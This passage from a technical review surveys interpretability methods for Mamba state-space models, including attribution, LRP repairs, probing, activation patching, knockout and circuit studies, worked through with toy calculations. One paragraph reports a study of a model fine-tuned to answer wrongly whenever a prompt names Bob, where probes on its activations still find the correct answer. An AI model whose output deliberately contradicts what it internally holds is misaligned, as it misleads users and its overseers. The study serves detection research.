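These scores add up to f(x) − f(x⁰), the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output with a total relevance of f and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. In a linear layer with weights w_ij from input i to output j, the relevance R_j of each output goes to the inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

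R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) R_j

LRP is designed for conservation, meaning that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the final scores add up to f. In a network of linear layers without bias terms, LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input. Nonlinear layers, of which Mamba has several kinds, need their own rules.

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need many passes through the model, which Mabrok and Zafari raise as an objection to gradient methods in general. Gradient × input needs only one forward and one backward pass to score all the tokens. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) timed all three methods on a Mamba with 130 million parameters. Gradient × input took 0.03 seconds per text, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, run with 30 samples per explanation, each took about 0.97 seconds.

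### How the gradient reverses a sign

In the toy model, token 3 has an input of 3 and a step size of 0.105, so it adds 0.315 to the output. With the step size held fixed, the derivative is 0.105, so gradient × input also gives 3 × 0.105 = 0.315.

In a selective model the step size depends on the input. Suppose that raising x_3 by one lowers Δ_3 by 0.1. The output is y_3 = exp(−Δ_3) h_2 + Δ_3 x_3, and its full derivative has an extra term:

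∂y_3/∂x_3 = Δ_3 + (dΔ_3/dx_3) × (x_3 − exp(−Δ_3) h_2)

= 0.105 − 0.1 × (3 − 1.247) = 0.105 − 0.175 = −0.070

Gradient × input is now 3 × (−0.070), or about −0.21, so token 3 gets a negative score even though it added 0.315 to the output.

The derivative mixes three effects of a slightly larger x_3. The layer has more input to write, which adds 0.105 per unit. The step size also shrinks, so the layer writes less of that input, which subtracts 0.300, and forgets less of the old state, which adds 0.125. The total, −0.070, correctly predicts the effect of a small change to x_3, but it is a poor guide to what token 3 contributed. The scores also no longer sum to the output. If only token 3's step size depends on its input, the three scores sum to 0.624 + 0.624 − 0.211 = 1.037, while the output is 1.563.

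Replacing token 3 has yet another effect, which depends on how the step size varies with x_3. In the toy model, Δ_3 = log(1 + e^(0.8 − x_3)) fits the numbers above. Setting x_3 to zero raises the step size to 1.171, so the layer keeps only 31 percent of its old state and the output falls from 1.563 to 0.430. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline that differs from the input only at token 3, would therefore give token 3 a score of 1.133. Of this, 0.315 comes from what the token added to the state and 0.818 from older content that the layer would otherwise have erased.

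The three candidate scores for one token, −0.21, 0.315 and 1.133, measure different things. The last matches the result of a deletion test in which the experimenter blanks the token and lets the step size change.

### Whether gradients explode or vanish

Mabrok and Zafari also argue that gradient-based explanations vary between runs and settings because gradients may vanish or explode over long sequences. They attribute this risk to the exponential in Ā = exp(ΔA) and to the recurrence.

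Along the state path of a single layer, growth is impossible, because the effect of an earlier state on a later one is a product of transitions, each between 0 and 1:

∂h_T/∂h_t = Ā_{t+1} ⋯ Ā_T

*MMA* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes Mamba as having both vanishing and exploding gradients, but its proof covers only vanishing gradients. As with the hidden attention weights, how much the gradient fades between two tokens depends on the sum of the step sizes between them, not on the number of tokens between them.

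Selection doesn't change this within one layer. An input affects Δ, B and C at its own position and, through the short convolution, at the next three. Any effect on the state then passes through the same shrinking factors as everything else. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that the full derivative of a layer's output with respect to an earlier input, selection included, shrinks at least exponentially with distance. They measured a roughly straight decline on a logarithmic scale in Mamba models of several sizes, both before and during training. In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) reach a compatible result about the stability of the state.

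A gradient that fades with distance can be an accurate explanation, because the model may also rely less on distant tokens. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify small images as sequences of 1,024 pixels, then added noise to one end of the sequence. Noise on the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67.4 to 12.6 percent, while noise on the first 32 cut it only to 65.8 percent. Small gradients on the early pixels would therefore have been accurate for this Mamba model. A transformer lost more from noise at the start.

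Growth has to come from other parts of the network. The derivative of the state with respect to the step size is A Ā_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t, which gets larger as the stored state and the input get larger. The gate multiplies two signals together, the projections can amplify them, and in upper layers one early word can alter the step sizes at every later position. There is evidence of large values in these places:

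- *Jamba* (2024) reports stable training up to 1.3 billion parameters, then large loss spikes in a model with 52 billion. Very large activations inside the Mamba layers caused the spikes, and extra normalisation there cured them.
- *Falcon Mamba* (2024) also reports unpredictable loss spikes, and its developers stabilised training by normalising B, C and Δ.
- In *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025), gradients rarely overflowed in plain Mamba. They overflowed often early in training in one bidirectional variant and throughout training in another.
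- Vo, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Token Dynamics of Deep Selective State Space Models*, analysed an idealised one-dimensional Mamba in continuous time and proved that its tokens either all shrink to zero or all grow without limit.

These results make Mabrok and Zafari's worry reasonable for a whole network, though the exponential they name isn't the cause. The results are also mostly about training, when the weights keep changing. An explanation uses the gradient of a finished model, and gradient × input gives the same scores for a given text on every run. SmoothGrad varies with its random noise, and Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline, so the complaint about settings is stronger than the complaint about runs.

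### Three repairs

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used conservation to find where gradient × input goes wrong in Mamba. They followed the total relevance backwards through a block and found three places where it changes. Their method, MambaLRP, fixes each one by treating some quantity as a constant during the backward pass, which changes the gradient but not the model's output. Below, [·] marks a quantity held constant.

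The SiLU activation computes y = x σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Gradient × input gives the input the output's relevance plus a leftover:

(∂f/∂y) · σ′(x) · x²

For x = 2, the output is 1.762 but the score is 2.182. For x = −2, the output is −0.238 and the score is +0.182, so the sign flips as well. Using y = x [σ(x)] fixes this by removing the leftover, so the input gets exactly the relevance of the output. The matrix Z in the fuller version of hidden attention does the same.

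The selective recurrence leaves a remainder because its parameters depend on the input. Writing θ_t for the transition, write and read terms at one step, the leftover is:

(∂f/∂θ_t)(∂θ_t/∂x_t) x_t + (∂f/∂θ_t)(∂θ_t/∂h_{t−1}) h_{t−1}

The second part appears because the derivation stores a copy of each input in the state, so that the read term can depend on the state. In the toy model the leftover is 3 × (−0.175), or −0.526, which is exactly the gap between 1.037 and 1.563. The repair holds all the parameters constant:

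h_t = [Ā_t] h_{t−1} + [B̄_t] x_t

y_t = [C_t] h_t

For a given text, the layer now behaves like an SSM without selection, and token 3 gets its 0.315 back.

The third failure is at the gate, where the block multiplies the recurrence's output z_A by the gate signal z_B. After the first two repairs, both signals are linear in the block's input, so their product is quadratic and gradient × input counts it twice. An output of 1.5 would get a relevance of 3. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by holding half of the product constant:

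y = 0.5 z_A z_B + 0.5 [z_A z_B]

Each branch then receives half of the gated output's relevance. The gate depends only on the current token's vector, so its half goes directly to the current position, however far back the state's content came from.

Holding the gate constant and sending all the relevance through the recurrence would also conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer either rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose between them with a deletion test. They measured the area under the logit curve when the lowest-ranked inputs were removed first, then subtracted the area when the highest-ranked were removed first. Higher scores are better, and a random ranking scores about zero. On ImageNet photographs, splitting the relevance scored 4.715 and holding the gate constant scored 3.592. They didn't test holding the recurrence's output constant, because that would cut off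 the branch that carries information over long distances.

MambaLRP also treats the denominators of normalisation layers as constants, a rule that earlier researchers had developed for transformers. A user marks all these quantities as constants and then computes gradient × input, which takes no longer than it would without the marking.

### How well the repairs work

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked conservation by comparing the sum of the scores with the model's output, using a 130-million-parameter Mamba on film reviews and Vim-S, a vision model, on ImageNet. The sums from MambaLRP were much closer to the output than those from gradient × input. The researchers attribute MambaLRP's remaining difference to bias terms, which do not belong to any input.

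The remainder can be much larger in other models. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) ran the same kind of check on two sizes of VMamba, a vision model that scans an image in four directions. For the two models respectively, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the logit was 82 and 86 percent with gradient × input, and 31 and 19 percent with MambaLRP. VMamba has more bias terms than Vim-S, and its normalisation layers add constants that absorb relevance. VMamba also has no output gate, so this check tests only some of the repairs.

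To see how much each repair matters, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left them out one at a time:

| Rules in use | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the SSM rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Nearly all of the benefit on ImageNet comes from the SSM rule. Without it, the ranking is barely better than random, even with the other two repairs. The full method also scored higher than the other attribution methods in the same study. These results are good evidence that real networks have a serious problem similar to the sign problem in the toy model.

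The repaired scores can also show when a model reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. In one test, a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters had to find the passkey 6300 in a long filler text that also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". The model produced the correct digits, but MambaLRP attributed the second part of the number to the room number. Changing the room number and running the model again would test whether the model relied on it.

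### What the constants leave out

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* describes relevance as flowing only along the value path once the selection terms are treated as constants. A token gets credit for what it wrote into the state, but not for making the layer keep or forget what other tokens wrote. In the toy model, token 3 gets 0.315, and the 0.818 that it kept from being erased goes to tokens 1 and 2. Likewise, if the phrase "ruled out" caused a layer to discard the diagnosis before it, the phrase would get no credit for the deletion, even though that could be its most important effect for a clinician.

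In the ablation, ignoring selection effects raised the ImageNet score from 0.144 to 4.715, but the only alternative tested was estimating them from the local slope. The result therefore doesn't show that the effects are unimportant. In the toy model, blanking the token has an effect of 1.133, while the slope gives −0.21 and the constant rule gives 0.315. The constant rule is closer but still misses most of the effect. Selection effects may therefore be large in real models, and the local derivative may be a bad way to measure them.

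Treating the normalisation denominator as a constant causes a similar problem. The last normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so a contribution that only lengthens the vector doesn't change the logit, but it still gets credit if the denominator is held constant. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) found that 32 to 44 percent of the classifier's readout direction in a video model has no effect on the logit for this reason. Their method replaces that direction with one averaged over the change that each block makes. However, it keeps the selection terms constant, so it also misses how the input affects remembering and forgetting.

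Conservation also allows scores to concentrate at one position. On 300 video clips, Trędowicz and colleagues found that MambaLRP gave the first frame the highest score in 67.0 percent of cases, compared with 6.2 percent expected by chance. The model's backward scan reaches the first frame last, just before the classifier reads the state, so that frame's tokens have had the least time to decay. READ ranked the first frame highest in 28.0 percent of cases, but it divides each frame's score by a measure of how easily any content could reach the classifier from that position, which lowers the first frame's score by design. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that the model depends heavily on the first frame.

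### Comparing with a reference input

Kakati and Puhan's method, MambaLIFT, brings the selection terms back without using the local slope. It explains the difference f(x) − f(x⁰) between the logits for an image and for a reference image. They run both through the model, record how much every internal quantity differs, and trace the output difference back to the pixels. The approach comes from DeepLIFT, an older method for ordinary neural networks. With δ for the change from the reference to the real input, the main rules are:

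- In a linear layer, each input contributes its change times its weight. Bias terms cancel because they are the same in both runs.
- A function of one variable, such as SiLU or the exponential, uses the ratio δy/δx in place of the derivative.
- The change in a product ab is b⁰δa + a⁰δb + δa δb. Each factor gets its own term and half of the joint term.
- The write term Δ_t B_t x_t has three factors. Each gets its own term, half of every two-way joint term that involves it, and a third of the three-way term.

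With a reference that sets only x_3 to zero, these rules give token 3 a score of 1.133 in the toy model, the full effect of blanking it. They split this score into 1.914 for the token's content and −0.781 for its step size. The small step size protected the older content, which adds 0.818 to its share, but it also reduced how much of x_3 the layer wrote, for which the halving rule subtracts 1.599. A rule that assigned the whole joint term to the step size would produce a different split with the same total.

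Kakati and Puhan checked conservation at 138 points inside the smaller VMamba and 194 inside the larger one, and the worst relative error was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The final scores matched the logit difference to about one part in ten million. On the smaller model, MambaLIFT takes about 2 seconds per reference image, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP. The main experiments average over four random-noise references. In deletion tests that replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 to MambaLRP's 3.88 on the smaller model and 3.81 to 3.72 on the larger. The two methods were about equal when the tests used blurred pixels instead.

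The scores can vary widely and still add up to the exact total. Kakati and Puhan tried other ways to divide the joint terms and to carry relevance back through time. One alternative kept the total exact, but the pixel rankings in its maps had a correlation of only 0.54 with the original rankings. Changing the reference from the average colour to black lowered the correlation to 0.11, again with exact totals. They also deliberately introduced an error in the SiLU rule that the conservation check did not detect.

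Kakati and Puhan warn that conservation is an accounting property and doesn't establish causal effect, and their own experiments support this. In each block of the smaller VMamba, they reset one mechanism to its reference value, measured how far the logit fell, and compared the drop with the relevance MambaLIFT had assigned to it. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the content that tokens write into the state, −0.09 for the selection terms and −0.11 for memory (what the state carries from one step to the next). Across the whole network, memory received 30 percent of the logit difference, yet resetting it raised the logit by an average of 29 percent of that difference.

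For very small changes, relevance and intervention agreed to within 0.14 percent. They disagreed when the changes were large enough for the mechanisms to interact, so that the effect of resetting several together was no longer the sum of the effects of resetting each one. In VMamba, MambaLIFT's relevance for memory couldn't predict even the direction of the effect of removing it. VMamba is a vision model with a single state coordinate per channel, and a language model with 16 or more might behave differently.

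## Probing, patching and circuit analysis

An experimenter can change a value inside the model and measure how the output responds, instead of scoring a part of the model. Researchers developed most of these techniques on transformers, and several groups have applied them to Mamba since 2024. Some have also used probes, which read internal values without changing them.

### What probes show

Mabrok and Zafari object that probes don't show how information got into the state. The model also might not use what a probe finds. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) note in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* that a flexible classifier can overstate what a model knows.

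A probe can read information from the state that has no effect on the layer's output at the current token. A state coordinate reaches the output only through the read term C_t, so it contributes nothing when its entry in C_t is zero. The same information may affect the output at the next token, because C_t changes with every token.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested linear probes on a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and incorrectly if it contained Bob. Probes trained on Alice prompts still tended to pick out the correct answer on Bob prompts, even though the model gave the wrong one. Those trained on easy Alice questions scored above 70 percent AUROC on hard Bob questions, where guessing scores 50. Such a probe could help to detect a model whose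 output contradicts the information in its activations. But the experiment also supports critics' warning that a probe can find information that doesn't determine the model's output.

These probes used the residual stream and treated the whole Mamba block, including the recurrence, as a black box, so they give no direct evidence about the hidden state. The same is true of the tuned lens, which Paulo and colleagues also tested. It uses a trained linear map at each layer to predict the next token from the residual stream. In Mamba, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth. At the earliest layers the lens mostly returned the input token, because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode and decode tokens.

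Their third technique, steering, changes the activations. They averaged the difference in the residual stream between answers that show a behavior and answers that don't, then added a multiple of this average during new runs. Steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size, and it barely affected sycophancy or refusal in either model.

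Paulo and colleagues also steered the hidden state directly, which was the only part of the study to use the recurrent structure. The state carries forward anything added to it, so one addition before the response can influence all the text that follows. In RWKV, another recurrent language model, a single addition computed from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" produced a story in French. State steering also worked in Mamba, but steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because the layer computes the state from the residual stream, so steering the residual stream already changes the state.

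### Where Mamba recalls facts

Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to find out where a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters recalls facts. They ran it on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which it completes with "basketball", and saved the activations. They then ran the same prompt with Pelé as the subject, which leads to "soccer", and replaced one activation in this run with the saved one. The indirect effect measures how far the patch restores the original answer:

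IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Each p is the probability of "basketball" in one run. If this probability is 0.8 with Jordan, 0.1 with Pelé and 0.45 after the patch, the indirect effect is 0.5.

Across 400 facts, patches to Mamba's residual stream had large effects at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. GPT models show the same pattern. The recurrence's outputs had large effects only at the end of the prompt, much like attention outputs in GPT. In transformers, the feed-forward layers matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. No part of Mamba specialised in this way, though the gate came closest, with weak effects concentrated at the subject.

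Sharma and colleagues also restored the residual stream at the subject while holding one part of each block at its Pelé value. Holding the block's final output weakened the effect of the restoration most, followed by holding the gate, and then the convolution and recurrence together. This order is partly inevitable, because the final output includes the contributions of the other parts.

They then tried to rewrite facts with ROME, a method that treats a weight matrix as a lookup table and changes one entry by adding a rank-one matrix. Each edit inserted a false fact and was meant to change the model's answer to a question and its paraphrases without changing facts about similar subjects. On 2,000 test cases, edits to any of three projection matrices worked across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output projection worked best. They also found that some facts are easy to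 decode from the subject's vector. For 10 of 26 relations, such as a country's capital, a single linear map estimated from five examples reproduced more than half of the model's answers. The same was true of 11 relations in a transformer of the same size.

These results support the view that transformer methods carry over to Mamba. They provide less evidence about the state, because the study treats the convolution and the recurrence as a single unit and patches only its output. The best matrix to edit also lies outside the recurrence. The experiments show where in the network a fact becomes available, but not how the state carries it from the subject to the end of the prompt.

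### Why a state is harder to patch than an attention edge

In a transformer, an experimenter can stop one token from attending to another by setting one attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. Sharma and colleagues tried to do the same in Mamba by subtracting one token's term, as given by the hidden attention matrix, from the recurrence's output at a later token. But the model could often still use the blocked token when copying text or recalling facts.

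The reason is the short convolution, which also feeds the token into the recurrence at the next three positions. In the toy model with the half-and-half filter, two-thirds of token 1's contribution to the last output arrives through position 2, so cutting the entry that links position 1 to the last output doesn't remove that share. In Mamba, the remaining contribution can't be subtracted exactly, because SiLU's output can't be split exactly between the tokens.

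Sharma and colleagues hid a token from all later positions in a layer by replacing its signal with an average value before it entered the convolution. They did this to about ten consecutive layers at a time. Replacing the subject's signal lowered the probability of the correct answer in the early layers and again around layers 43 to 48, where Mamba seems to pass information about the subject to later tokens. Replacing the other tokens' signals in early-middle layers lowered that probability by up to half. Because the method hides a token from all later positions at once, it can't show whether the last token received the subject's information directly or through a token in between.

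Patching the hidden state itself is coarser still, because the state has already merged the tokens. Without the convolution, the toy model's state after two tokens is 1.386. Changing the first input from 2 to 4 raises it to 2.079, and so does changing the second input from 1 to 2. Copying 2.079 into the original run raises the final output from 1.563 to 2.186, but an experimenter can't tell which token made the difference. The patch also affects every later output, whereas cutting an attention edge directly affects only one position.

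A real layer has thousands of channels with several coordinates each, so an experimenter can patch only some of them, but each coordinate still mixes all the earlier tokens. Experimenters usually address this by comparing two prompts that differ in a single word, so that any difference between the states must originate from that word. The comparison doesn't show how the difference reached the state, because in upper layers the vectors of later tokens have also changed in response to that word, and they contribute to the state too.

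### The 2025 knockout study

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* returned to cutting single connections, by setting individual entries of the hidden attention matrix to zero in windows of nine consecutive layers. The researchers tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and the transformer GPT-2 on 672 facts that all the models got right. In every model, cutting the connections from the subject to the last token in late-intermediate layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. This agrees with what Sharma, Atkinson and Bau found with a less selective cut.

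GPT-2 depended on the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", in its early layers, while the SSMs depended on them in later layers. Unlike the SSMs, GPT-2 also relied heavily on the first token of the text. Earlier research links that reliance to the requirement that attention weights sum to 1, a constraint SSMs don't have.

The researchers argue that their simple method works because it reproduces the patterns known from transformers. But the method doesn't cover the convolution, so information can still leak through it. If cutting a connection lowers the probability of the answer, the connection probably mattered, but if the cut has no effect, the connection may be unimportant or the information may have arrived through a neighbouring position.

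One result suggests that a large effect can be misleading. In Mamba-1, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. The researchers couldn't explain this, but they acknowledge that knockout creates unnatural conditions. Removing information shouldn't make a model almost certain of the right answer, so the cut may push the later computation into a range it never reaches on normal text.

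The study also sorted each layer's channels by their learned decay rates, which transformers lack, and cut only the slowest third or the fastest third. Cutting the slow channels between the subject and the last token had nearly the same effect as cutting all channels, while cutting the fast ones had little effect. The equations make this plausible, since a fast channel has usually lost most of the information about the subject by the end of the prompt. However, the sorting uses only the fixed part of the decay, so a channel in the fast group can still retain a token for a long time if the step sizes after that token are small.

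### Circuits for names and repeated text

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can carry out a task on its own. Several groups had already applied circuit analysis to particular tasks in SSMs by November 2025, when Mabrok and Zafari wrote that it "has not yet been systematically applied to SSM architectures".

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. Each prompt names three people, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then says that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone, stopping just before the recipient's name. The correct continuation is "Lucas", the only name that has appeared just once. The model chose the correct name on about 96 percent of prompts.

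They first swapped the activations in one layer for those from a prompt with a different name. Layers 0 and 39 (counting from zero) mattered most. They then blocked all the layers from moving task-relevant information between tokens and restored them one at a time until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 39 and 15 were in every minimal set found this way, but layer 0 was missing from 82 percent of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to process most names in place, while layer 39 combines information across the sentence.

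Next, they examined layer 39 in detail:

- They patched each tap of its convolution separately and found that the one reading the previous token carried the name. The recurrence therefore receives each name one position late.
- They patched the hidden state at different positions. The name mattered from the token after it up to the end of the prompt, and the layer's output mattered only at the last token.
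- They averaged the recurrence's input for each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's answer as intended in more than 95 percent of cases.

The last result is the evidence that the layer stores names linearly, as directions that can be added and subtracted. But the swap changed the input to the recurrence, not the state. That input also determines Δ, B and C, so the swap may have changed how strongly the layer stored the name as well as which name it stored.

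The averages for the first three names were interchangeable, but those for the two repeated names fitted much less well. Earlier layers must already have processed repeated names differently, so layer 39 doesn't perform the whole task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not determine what happens before layer 39 or how later layers decode its output. They analyzed the convolution and the state but got little insight from plotting the step sizes, so the role of selection remained unexplained.

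Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found a similar one-position delay in a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters. They studied induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. Their method, path patching, changes one activation and lets the change spread only along chosen routes. They worked backwards from the output:

1. Changing layer 17's state just before the second A reduced the score for B the most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most others had almost none.
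2. Of all the inputs that had gone into that state, the one at the token after the first B mattered most.
3. That input depended on both A and B, which the convolution had combined.

The model thus writes the pair into the state one token later than necessary. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif and don't know why it occurs. Their method covers the convolution and the state in detail but doesn't explain how the decay preserves the pair or what the gate does.

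They conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm for induction. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B, and a head in a later layer finds it there. In Mamba, a convolution and a recurrence in the same layer perform both steps. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) instead emphasise how the architectures differ. Using causal interventions on associative recall, they found that transformers and an SSM called Based store key-value pairs by induction as they read the text. The other SSMs seemed to form the association only at the last state, in a single layer.

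The two accounts may be compatible. If the recurrence stores a pair in its state but doesn't output it until the query arrives, patching the layer's outputs would reveal the pair only at the end, while patching its state would reveal it much earlier. When Mamba appears to make an association therefore depends on which part of the layer the experimenter examines.

### Recall as a hash table

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* goes further than these studies by designing a recall circuit first and then checking whether trained models contain it. The researchers removed the gate, the step sizes, the decay and the nonlinearities, which left a convolution and this recurrence:

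h_t = h_{t−1} + x̂_t B_tᵀ

ŷ_t = h_t C_t

The vector x̂_t is the convolution's output, and the state h_t is a matrix. At the position of a value, x̂_t holds both the value v and the key k before it. The circuit computes B_t from the key half, so it adds the product v kᵀ to the state. At the position of a query q, the circuit computes C_t from q, and the layer returns the sum of v (kᵀq) over all stored pairs. If the vectors for different keys are perpendicular, kᵀq is zero for every key except the matching one, and the output is the right value.

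Exact recall of this kind needs a state with as many rows and columns as the vocabulary has words. A smaller model can use shorter vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, and the other pairs then add noise to the answer. The researchers compare this to a hash table, which stores items under compressed keys and tolerates occasional collisions. For embedding size D, state size N, vocabulary size V and F stored facts, they derive the probability of recalling one queried fact:

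p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 log V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 facts, 1,024 words and 16 state coordinates, an embedding size of 65 gives a recall probability of about 98 percent. Doubling the number of facts to 32 lowers it to about 82 percent. The accuracy of trained models followed the predicted curve closely.

The researchers compared the trained model with the designed circuit using combinations of weights that stay the same under rotation, because a trained model could implement the same circuit with rotated weights. In a simplified Mamba trained on the task, queries matched only the stored keys and the output used only the stored values, almost exactly as designed. Removing the convolution made recall, which had been nearly perfect, fail completely.

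This is the most complete account of how an SSM state stores information, but the model it covers lacks much of what makes Mamba selective. That model has no decay, so nothing in its state fades. Complete Mamba models trained on the same tasks follow the same kind of curve, but only after the researchers fitted a constant to them. The circuit also explains why a convolution would join a key to its value, but it does not explain the full delay in pretrained models. The circuit writes the pair at the position of B, while the 130-million-parameter model writes it one token later.

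Mabrok and Zafari's statement is therefore wrong if it means that nobody had found circuits in SSMs, but more defensible if the emphasis is on "systematically". The circuit studies of pretrained models cover short, artificial tasks in models with at most 370 million parameters, and no group has traced a circuit through every component of a large model. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists basic open questions about recurrent models, including how the state stores and updates information, whether it represents more features than it has dimensions, and how to trace causal effects from one update to the next.

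### Scaling a suspected bottleneck

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use similar tools to improve a model's behavior, while most of these studies try to explain it. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, they split each layer's weights into sparsely used components and measured how the model spreads its computation across them. Layer 20 stood out on this measure, and removing it changed the model's predictions far more than removing either neighbouring layer. They interpret it as a bottleneck, where varied information must pass through a narrow set of parameters.

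They then looked for directions in layer 20's activations to amplify, which they call delta-sensitive subspaces after the step size Δ. They chose the 668 of 768 whose activations varied most across a large body of text, then set each one to zero in turn and measured how much next-word accuracy fell. They multiplied by 5 the 435 that caused a drop of at least 2 percent, and by 2 another 155 that had little effect. This required no retraining. Across six benchmarks and seven SSMs (five, according to the paper's ICML listing), performance rose by an average of 8.27 percent.

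The gain is useful if it holds up, but it is weak evidence for a bottleneck. The intervention amplifies 590 of 768 directions (77 percent), which is too many to call a narrow channel. Amplifying most of a layer's activations also increases the layer's influence relative to the rest of the network, which could improve results on these benchmarks even if there was no bottleneck.

Mohan and colleagues' results on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also conflict. They report a gain of 17.5 percent, but in their comparison of different targets on the same benchmark, the model scores 72.5 percent when the chosen directions in layer 20 are targeted, the same as the unmodified model. Targeting random directions lowers the score to 67.0 percent, and targeting layer 21 lowers it to 59.0 percent.

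As further support, Mohan and colleagues trained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. At 130 million parameters, it averaged 81.67 percent on the long-context benchmark RULER, compared with 72.57 for the original Mamba and 78.33 for the steered version. But Stable-Mamba combines seven kinds of change, including new gates, several timescales of memory and some sparse attention. The researchers didn't test these changes separately, so we can't tell from the improvement which problem they fixed.

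The method uses the activations of the recurrent block and the hidden attention weights, but doesn't examine the convolution or the gate. Despite the name of the subspaces, the selection doesn't vary Δ either. A finer decomposition attributes much of the bottleneck to the bias term that sets the default step size. Changing only that bias would test the explanation more directly than multiplying hundreds of activation directions at once.

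## Dynamical-systems analysis of simple recurrent networks

A recurrent model updates its hidden state by the same rule for every text. Attribution explains one output for one text, and patching usually compares two runs, so neither describes this rule. Researchers working between neuroscience and machine learning have studied it directly in recurrent networks older than Mamba. They treat each network as a dynamical system, in which the current state and input determine the next state. The best argument for this approach is that someone who understands the rule knows how the network computes its answer and can predict how it will respond to untried inputs. Mabrok and Zafari want research on SSMs to produce explanations of this kind.

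The rule has the form

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

In an SSM layer, F is linear in the old state once the token-dependent terms are fixed, but it is nonlinear in older networks such as the plain or "vanilla" recurrent network, the LSTM, and the GRU, which resembles an LSTM but has fewer gates. In these older networks, the same word can therefore move the state by different amounts depending on the current state.

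### Finding the states that stay put

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, set out the method that most later studies follow. Nobody can plot a state made of hundreds of numbers, so they search it for landmarks, the most useful being fixed points, where the state stops moving. In the version for networks that read tokens, the steps are:

1. Run the trained network on ordinary inputs and save many of the hidden states it visits.
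2. From each saved state, search for a nearby state that the update leaves almost unchanged when there is no input. The search minimises q(h) = ½‖h − F(h, 0)‖², which is zero at a fixed point. States where q is small but not zero are called slow points.
3. Near each of these points, replace F with its best linear approximation.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the linear system, which give the rates at which small displacements grow or fade.

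Running the network without input until its state stops changing also finds fixed points, but only the stable ones, called attractors. This method misses saddle points, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few. Starting the search from visited states keeps it in regions that the network uses.

The linear approximation in step 3 is

Δh_t ≈ J_rec Δh_{t−1} + J_inp x_t

where Δh is the displacement from the fixed point. The recurrent Jacobian J_rec gives the effect of a small change in the old state, and the input Jacobian J_inp gives the effect of the input. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors, J_rec simply multiplies the displacement by a number λ at every step. The displacement fades if λ is smaller than 1 in magnitude and grows if it is larger. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate as it fades or grows.

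An eigenvalue can be converted into a memory time, measured in tokens:

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

A fading displacement shrinks to 37 percent of its original size after τ tokens. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a memory time τ of about 10 tokens, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 gives about 1,000, so a small change in an eigenvalue near 1 greatly changes the memory time.

A network with a single unit is enough to try the method by hand:

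h_t = tanh(1.5 h_{t−1} + x_t)

The recurrent unit h_t = tanh(1.5h_{t−1} + x_t) has fixed points at −0.859, 0 and 0.859 when the input is zero. The eigenvalue at a fixed point h is 1.5(1 − h²), which is 1.5 at zero and 0.39 at the other two. Zero is therefore unstable and the outer points are stable, so the unit can store one bit. A one-step pulse switches the unit from low to high if it pushes the state past zero, which requires an input above 1.5 × 0.859 = 1.288. A pulse of 2 is enough, but after a pulse of 1 the state returns to −0.859.

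Gradient × input would miss the pulse's effect. Ten steps after the pulse of 2, the derivative of the state with respect to the pulse is about 0.0002, so the pulse's score is near zero, even though the state would be −0.859 instead of 0.859 without it. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, if computed exactly, would attribute the whole difference to the pulse. Neither score gives the threshold of 1.288, which follows directly from the fixed points.

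### Stored bits and rhythms

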